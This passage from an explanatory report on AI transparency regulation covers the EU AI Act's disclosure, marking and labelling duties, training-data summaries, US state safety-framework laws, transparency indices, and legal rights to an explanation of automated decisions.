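- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs", without an explanation of what that means for the user.

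One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers will probably need to add reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice and services for children. The system must also disclose that it is AI if a person asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, are harder to cover because a provider can't always predict whom they will contact. The European Commission wants providers to build agents that identify themselves as AI whenever they are reasonably likely to interact with a person. An agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, so one that emails a restaurant to book a table should reveal that it is AI and which customer it represents. It should also identify itself as AI to that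 customer at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

Disclosing the customer's identity goes beyond the Act, since Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The disclosure is sensible, because a restaurant needs to know who is responsible for a booking. But an authority that fined a provider solely for omitting it would find little support in the article's wording.

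### Marking generated content

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission treats these as two requirements, so an invisible mark isn't enough if nobody has a tool to read it. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable with other providers' tools, reliable in normal conditions and robust against alterations and attacks, as far as technically feasible.

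Standard editing is exempt from the marking requirement, as are changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission applies these exceptions to spellchecking, noise reduction and translation, but not to summaries or to paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. It also excludes source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages that only machines will process.

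Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by their first exposure to the content. For marking, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to verify the content. The mark therefore informs only people who are already suspicious enough to check, unless a platform reads it and displays a label for everyone. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require this of platforms that only distribute other people's content.

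### Labels on deepfakes and texts

Deployers must label deepfakes so that people can recognise them without a special tool. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It may be enough that the content would fool part of its foreseeable audience, whereas the test under Article 50(1) is based on the average person.

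If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a digitally de-aged actor can qualify for this lighter requirement.

Article 50 places no labelling duty on private individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which leaves out a common way for deepfakes to reach the public. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and share them on social media. The provider must still mark the output, but the Act does not require the person who posts the video or the platform that hosts it to add a visible label. Other laws may require one, and large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks.

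Deployers must also label text generated or manipulated by AI that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the review to include fact-checking, not just grammar correction. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. A newspaper that follows these rules can publish AI-written articles without telling its readers. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to make someone answerable for an article's accuracy, but not if it is to let readers know whether AI wrote it.

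Article 50(3) also requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups using data such as facial images. An exhibition that estimates visitors' ages from their faces could put a notice at each entrance. Article 50(3) doesn't require the notice to give the reason for estimating ages, though data protection law may require an explanation.

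### The code of practice on marking and labelling

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 50(2) and 50(4). Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The final text, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), has one section for providers and one for deployers. The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that judgement the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

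Providers that sign the code generally have to mark images, audio and video with digitally signed metadata, which states that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content. The code requires both because no single technique currently satisfies all four of the Act's quality requirements (Bontcheva et al.). Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs neither. The news technology body IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where media files come from, meets the metadata criteria, although the code doesn't name it.

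Signatories must also offer a detection tool, usually free of charge. They can limit access to watermark detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because these detectors are less reliable and may mislead people. This limit may prevent a teacher from using the detector to check whether AI wrote an essay, but it may also spare a student an accusation based on a false result.

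Deployers that sign the code label deepfakes and covered texts with a visible icon based on the letters "AI", either the EU's version or an equivalent. For audio, they can use a short spoken disclaimer, or a distinctive sound if they run a campaign to explain it. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a sound alone is not enough to notify people that they are talking to AI.

One definition in the code is narrower than the law. Bontcheva and colleagues count a text as covered only if nobody has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and nobody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act, a text needs a label if either safeguard is missing. For example, if a website publishes AI-written articles that nobody has checked, but its owner accepts editorial responsibility, the Act requires labels even though a literal reading of the code would not. Signatories should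 follow the Act here because the code can't override it.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the providers' section. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta and Google nevertheless criticised the growing complexity of the rules, and that Meta warned that too many different labels could end up "overwhelming people".

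Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, but it changes how authorities supervise a company, which makes the code somewhat less voluntary in practice. The European Commission says authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the code and may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects them to compare their measures with the code's and warns that authorities may request information from them more often.

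### The transitional period for marking

Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection requirements. Providers that launched systems later had to comply immediately. The European Commission confirms that the extra time did not cover the other duties in Article 50. An older chatbot, for example, had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, even if its provider was still working on a watermark.

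Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. For texts on matters of public interest, the duty depends on the publication date, so an article generated by AI in July needs a label if its publisher released it in September without human review.

### Meeting one article and failing another

Suppose a vendor's chatbot interviews loan applicants and gives the bank a creditworthiness score. The vendor meets Article 50 because the chatbot opens with "You are talking to an AI system", and the vendor marks its messages and provides a detection tool. But the loan officer sees only a score of 62, and the instructions don't explain whether that is good, how often the system is wrong or when to distrust it. The vendor will therefore be in breach of Article 13 once the high-risk duties apply.

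Suppose the vendor supplies excellent instructions and a score that loan officers can interpret, but the chatbot introduces itself as "Sophie from the loans team", with a photograph of a woman. The vendor meets Article 13 but breaches Article 50, because the chatbot is presented to customers as a person.

Article 26(11) also requires the bank itself to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Without this information, an applicant who knows that "Sophie" is AI may still assume that it only collects answers for a human to assess. The European Commission allows companies to combine this information with the Article 50 notice, provided that people receive both.

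### Whether "sufficiently transparent" has a measure

An authority could easily establish that the chatbot called itself Sophie, but a breach of Article 13 could be much harder to prove because the Act has no scale or threshold for "sufficiently transparent", which is the main criticism of the phrase. IEEE 7001, by contrast, has numbered levels of transparency. If the vendor added three reasons to each score, two assessors might disagree about whether that was sufficient under Article 13, and they would find nothing in the article to settle it.

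Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, use it appropriately and fulfil their own duties, so an assessor can judge the system against those aims. For a credit-scoring system, the assessor could give loan officers some past cases and count how often they misread the score. But the article does not require such a trial or set a pass mark.

Standards and guidelines are supposed to supply the measure that critics say is missing. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, and Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines for applying several articles, including Article 13. Article 50 suggests that this can work. Its phrase "clear and distinguishable" is hardly more precise than Article 13's "sufficiently transparent", but a company can now compare its chatbot's notice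 with the Commission's list of inadequate disclosures.

That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the guidelines arrived less than two weeks before companies had to comply. Even the code's detailed rules on marking let companies rely on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, subject to review by the authorities. Specifying a notice is also much easier than specifying how well a loan officer must understand a score. Standards for Article 13 may therefore focus on the documents a provider must supply, because an assessor can check those without testing whether anyone understands them.

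## What developers of general-purpose models disclose

Information about a general-purpose model has three main audiences. Regulators use it to check the developer's conduct, and companies that build on the model use it to make products that work and comply with the law. The third is the public, including people with a direct stake, such as authors whose books may be in the training data. The public usually gets the least information. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft published by NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect public documents to be less complete than those for customers or regulators, particularly where trade secrets are involved.

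### How Article 53 divides the information

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to regulators, companies and the public, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page as amended to July 2026. Developers must write technical documentation with at least the items in Annex XI, but they only have to hand it over if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. They must give companies that intend to build on the model at least the items in Annex XII and enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

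| Information | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and licence | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Design choices and training methods | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Training data | Type, origin, selection, quantity and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation | Summary on an official template |
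| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Test results | Yes, in more detail for the most powerful models | As far as needed to understand capabilities and limitations | No duty |

Authorities must keep the information they obtain confidential, and the developer's duty to inform other companies doesn't override trade secrets. The developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Article 53 doesn't require it to publish the policy.

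Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two documentation duties but still have to publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists further duties for their developers, including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. Most of that information also goes to the regulator.

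### The code of practice and its documentation form

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two annexes and shows whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while downstream companies get only a range. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release and normally answer a downstream company's request for more information within 14 days. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of what they document.

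The code also has a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office a framework, which describes how they manage severe risks, and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can sign the chapters separately, and xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency chapter.

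### The public summary of training content

The training summary is the only document that Article 53 requires developers to publish. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the types and rough amounts of training data. The second covers the data's sources: public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

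Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and should help people with legitimate interests to exercise and enforce their rights. The field on crawled websites is probably the most useful for this purpose. Developers are supposed to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

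OpenAI completed the form in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI reports training the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and one public dataset, Common Crawl. It also reports using data from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

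In the summary's field for domain names, OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticks "Other" rather than yes or no, and refers to "broad partnerships". It gives the period of crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and it doesn't explain in the summary who collected the earlier material.

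A newspaper could learn from this summary which crawler to block in future, but not whether the training data included its own articles. It would need to know that before deciding whether to complain, negotiate or sue.

### How good the published summaries are

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues, working with the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, found only five documents to assess. One, for Microsoft's Phi-4, merely resembled the template. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't yet fine developers for breaching it.

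Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 on 7 August, five days after the Commission's power to fine began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published them. The power to fine therefore seems to have at least increased the number of summaries.

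The quality of the summaries has improved less. The researchers score each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether it includes a contact address, and combine the scores into two grades, giving more weight to important points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find, understand and act on it. On the December tracker, the best grades went mostly to smaller or publicly funded developers, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI scored above C+ on either measure. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

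The AI Accountability Lab found similar omissions across developers in August. None named the websites it had crawled. Most disclosed that they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some hedged. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which doesn't reveal whether it used the measure for that model. The summaries were also hard to find. The lab came across some only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's other documentation.

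These grades measure quality, not legal compliance. The researchers treat optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a lawful summary can lose points. One researcher scored each of the first five summaries and a second checked the result, which is less reliable than two independent scores. High marks are also easier to earn with simple training data. Bria AI, for example, scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure. Some of the 46 "missing" summaries may not be legally required, because one summary can sometimes cover several versions of a model.

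But regardless of how the scores are weighted, the large developers left out the domain names, which the template has a field for. The tracker cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary rules.

California has a similar law on training data, AB 2013, with similar results. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI disclosed little about intellectual property beyond saying that its datasets include public-domain data and data that "may be protected by copyright". The law requires only a "high-level summary", and Goodwin thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their disclosures to meet this requirement without revealing dataset details that could be trade secrets.

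### Publication duties in California and New York

The main US state laws on powerful models focus more on safety than on training data. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires two kinds of public document.

Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models, responds to incidents and governs these decisions internally. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. In it, the larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators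 were involved.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Larger developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about incident reports.

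New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and like that law it will require large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports. It is stricter on incidents, which developers will have to report to the state within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

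Under California law, a large developer publishes its safety framework, with redactions, whereas under the EU code it sends the framework to the AI Office and publishes at most a summary. In practice, Europeans can read the framework on the company's website because California law requires the company to publish it.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework helps outsiders only if it contains commitments they can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

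The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score doesn't mean that a framework breaches SB 53 or the EU code. Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young field. They also scored what the companies promise in the documents, which may differ from what the companies do.

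The finding about vague language is more relevant to the law. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and often didn't make clear who had the final decision. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. The law may reward vagueness, because a promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause when a model passes a specific test. The study was published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

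### The Hiroshima framework and NIST's draft

The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The code calls on them to publish transparency reports on all significant new releases, covering capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. In February 2025, the OECD launched a separate reporting framework to show how organisations apply the code. Organisations answer a questionnaire about their practices, from risk assessment and security to incident management and labelling of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare how companies describe their own procedures, but may learn little about a particular model.

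NIST's draft, by contrast, covers models and datasets but not organisations. NIST released it in July 2026 and accepted comments until 16 September. It plans to submit a revised version to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI standards, so the text could eventually become an international standard alongside ISO/IEC 12792. Following it would be voluntary.

The draft's model template has eight fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the first is mandatory. Governance is recommended and the other six are optional. A company could therefore conform to the basic template by identifying the model and disclosing nothing about how it was trained or tested. A more detailed "default profile" recommends information on training and evaluation, and makes some items mandatory in certain conditions,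 such as the licence terms if outsiders can use the model. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular industry or region, but a company can also choose a profile other than the default.

Amironesei and Dunietz include correctness among the qualities documents should have, which goes further than ISO/IEC's definition of transparency. But they also want documents to be "judicious", which includes leaving out proprietary information. If a buyer needs details of the training data that the developer regards as secret, their draft lets the developer decide whether to disclose them.

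It is also narrow in scope, covering a model's architecture and parameters but not the filters, interface and other components around the model in a finished product, because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that many of the most significant risks come from how these components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This seems right for consumers, who use ChatGPT or Gemini rather than a bare model. If a chatbot's maker removed a filter, the chatbot could become less safe even though the model's documentation was still accurate.

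### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing documentation long before these laws. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document giving a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. A system card covers both the model and the safeguards around it. The largest developers' system cards have become long reports on safety tests. Companies use both terms loosely, so a document's title doesn't reliably show what it contains.

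Developers mostly decide for themselves what to document, and often provide no documentation at all. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that found only 44.2% of models had model cards. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that even OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions of training data in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with far less detail than the EU template.

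Large developers usually publish a model card or system card on the day of release, but not always. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. For the models it covers, SB 53 now makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory by setting when developers must publish a transparency report and what it must contain at minimum. Developers can include the report in a model card or system card instead of publishing a separate document.

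The same terms can refer to very different documents:

| Term | Used in | What it is | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A company's policy for managing catastrophic risks | The public, with redactions |
| Safety and security framework | EU code of practice | A similar policy for models with systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
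| Reporting framework | Hiroshima Process | A questionnaire about an organisation's practices | The public |
| Transparency report | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A document about one model, due by its release | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | Hiroshima code of conduct | A document about a significant new release | The public |
| Model documentation | EU code of practice | A form that combines Annexes XI and XII | Regulators and downstream companies |
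| Documentation artifact | NIST's draft | Any record that describes a model or dataset | The public |
| Model card or system card | Industry | A document with contents that the developer largely chooses | Usually the public |

When a company says it has "published its transparency report", the report could be a list of a model's languages and intended uses or a detailed account of the model's safety tests.

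### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what developers disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. For example, a company gets a point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data and another for releasing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

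Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a very high one. Companies disclosed least about how they built their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero in this category.

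The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and much of its sharp fall in 2025 may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and companies that prepare reports tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is better evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 than of how much it had declined, and it predates both SB 53 and the Commission's power to impose fines.

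### Whether disclosure to a regulator is enough

Developers withhold details mainly for reasons of security and competition. A full account of a model's weaknesses, or of the tests its safeguards failed, could help an attacker. Companies also spend heavily on finding and filtering data, and a rival could use a detailed description of their methods to copy them without bearing the cost. NIST's draft recognises both concerns, and the AI Act and SB 53 make allowances for trade secrets. For those who share these concerns, a confidential report to a regulator is the best solution, because an expert can check the company's conduct without making its secrets public.

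The case for public disclosure is that the public needs the information for purposes that a regulator doesn't serve. The AI Office can check whether a developer has a copyright policy, but it won't tell a photographer that her pictures are in the training data or bring a copyright claim for her. Customers choosing between models and researchers studying the effects of AI can't use information that only the regulator sees. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. It reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are.

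Secrecy is much easier to justify for some items than for others. There is good reason to give the details of a test on biological weapons only to a regulator. It's harder to see how a list of crawled websites would help an attacker, although it could help a competitor or a claimant's lawyer. Judging by IBM's score, a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than consumers do, and it has less to lose from revealing its methods than a company with a leading model.

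SB 53's rule on redactions is a partial compromise, because readers should at least learn that a developer withheld something and why. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives no such notice. The field for domain names contains a list of categories, and the field for additional comments contains "N/A". A reader who didn't know the template's requirements could easily think the answer was complete.

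## What counts as an explanation

A company can publish everything it knows about how it built a model without telling a job applicant why the model rejected her. She needs an explanation of that particular output. The frameworks differ on what such an explanation should contain, and EU law provides two rights to an explanation, each with its own conditions.

### How the frameworks define explainability

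NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. Suppose an employer uses software that scores CVs. The software would be explainable if there were an account of what it looks for and how it combines those items. It would be interpretable if a recruiter who saw a score of 40 knew what that meant for the job and why the candidate got it. NIST expects both qualities to help people who operate, oversee or use a system. As with its definition of transparency, it is unclear whether this includes a rejected candidate.

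ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, adopts this definition and adds that explainability answers the question "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one. NIST uses the term "interpretability" for answering that question. A supplier that promises "explainability" might therefore mean a description of how the system works, while its customer expects reasons for individual results.

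ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), gives a newer definition. Under this technical specification, a system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and does not distinguish it from interpretability, although it notes that some people do.

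The OECD's Principle 1.3 is more useful to the rejected candidate than NIST's definitions. It is meant to let people challenge an output that harms them, so she can judge an explanation by whether it helps her challenge the rejection.

The AI Act defines neither explainability nor interpretability. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) complains that the Act uses these words and "transparency" interchangeably, and that there is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. The paper seems to quote the Commission's 2021 proposal instead of the final Act, but both complaints still largely hold.

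### Rationales and justifications

In ISO/IEC TS 6254, a rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification identifies grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the applicant's debts would also have been enough for a refusal, "Your debts are too high" is a justification but not a rationale. Under the specification, either can count as an explanation if people can understand it.

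The specification also sorts explanations by who wants them and why. A developer may want to find a bug, a doctor may want to know whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis, and a judge may want to know how far to trust a risk score for bail. ISO/IEC lists properties to consider, such as the audience's expertise and the explanation's completeness and depth. It also lists forms an explanation can take, including numbers, pictures, text and examples.

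The technical methods fall into four main groups:

- Empirical analysis studies a system's behaviour, for example by examining its errors or removing parts of it.
- Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. Local methods explain one output, and global methods explain how the model generally works.
- Inherently interpretable components have a structure that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules.
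- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the system's design, for example by having it generate reasons alongside its answer.

This catalogue is useful, but organisations must still decide which method suits their purpose. For people affected by a decision, ISO/IEC suggests emphasising what they can understand and control, and accepts that an explanation may prioritise being easy to understand over accurately reflecting how the system works. A company that follows this advice could give an applicant a clear, helpful explanation that is only loosely connected to how the software scored her.

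### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right has three conditions:

- The deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a system for critical infrastructure.
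- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, such as many medical devices. EU or national law can also create exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that these limits may leave the article with little practical effect.

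The employer must provide the explanation, even though the vendor usually knows more about the software. The employer may depend on what the vendor supplies under Article 13, which requires output that deployers can interpret. Article 86 doesn't specify a method or define the "main elements" of a decision. The accompanying recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds only that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

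It's unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), and the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone this article. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before those rules start in December 2027, and perhaps none afterwards if its software qualifies for the omnibus's exemption for older systems (omnibus text, EUR-Lex). That argument seems the more natural reading of the law, though no court has settled the question.

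### The right to an explanation in data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already lets people obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

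A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied.

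The woman went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check whether its account was accurate.

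The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but didn't adopt the expert's list. However complex the process, the company must explain to the person affected the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it.

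The court also suggested that a national court could find an explanation sufficient if the company tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, for example "with €200 less debt, you would have got the contract".

The words "actually applied" matter because Dun & Bradstreet's account contradicted the refusal. If the score the operator used differed from the one the woman received, the company had to explain how it reached the operator's score, and a plausible account of another calculation was not enough. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 6254, the GDPR requires a rationale, not just a justification.

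Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that member states can't decide the question in advance. This denies the company the final say that it largely has under ISO/IEC 12792 or NIST's draft templates. The woman may still never see the formula, but an independent body can compare it with the explanation she received.

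The right is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, since it mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. However, the court interpreted that condition broadly in an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By the same reasoning, a CV score probably counts if an employer rejects nearly everyone below the pass mark. If recruiters read every CV and often depart from the score, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 instead.

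### Two explanations of one score

These requirements leave a lot open. Suppose, for example, that a CV scorer starts every applicant at 80 points and sets the pass mark at 50. It deducts a total of 30 points for an employment gap, short experience, or both, and another 10 for a missing keyword. An applicant with all three scores 40 and fails.

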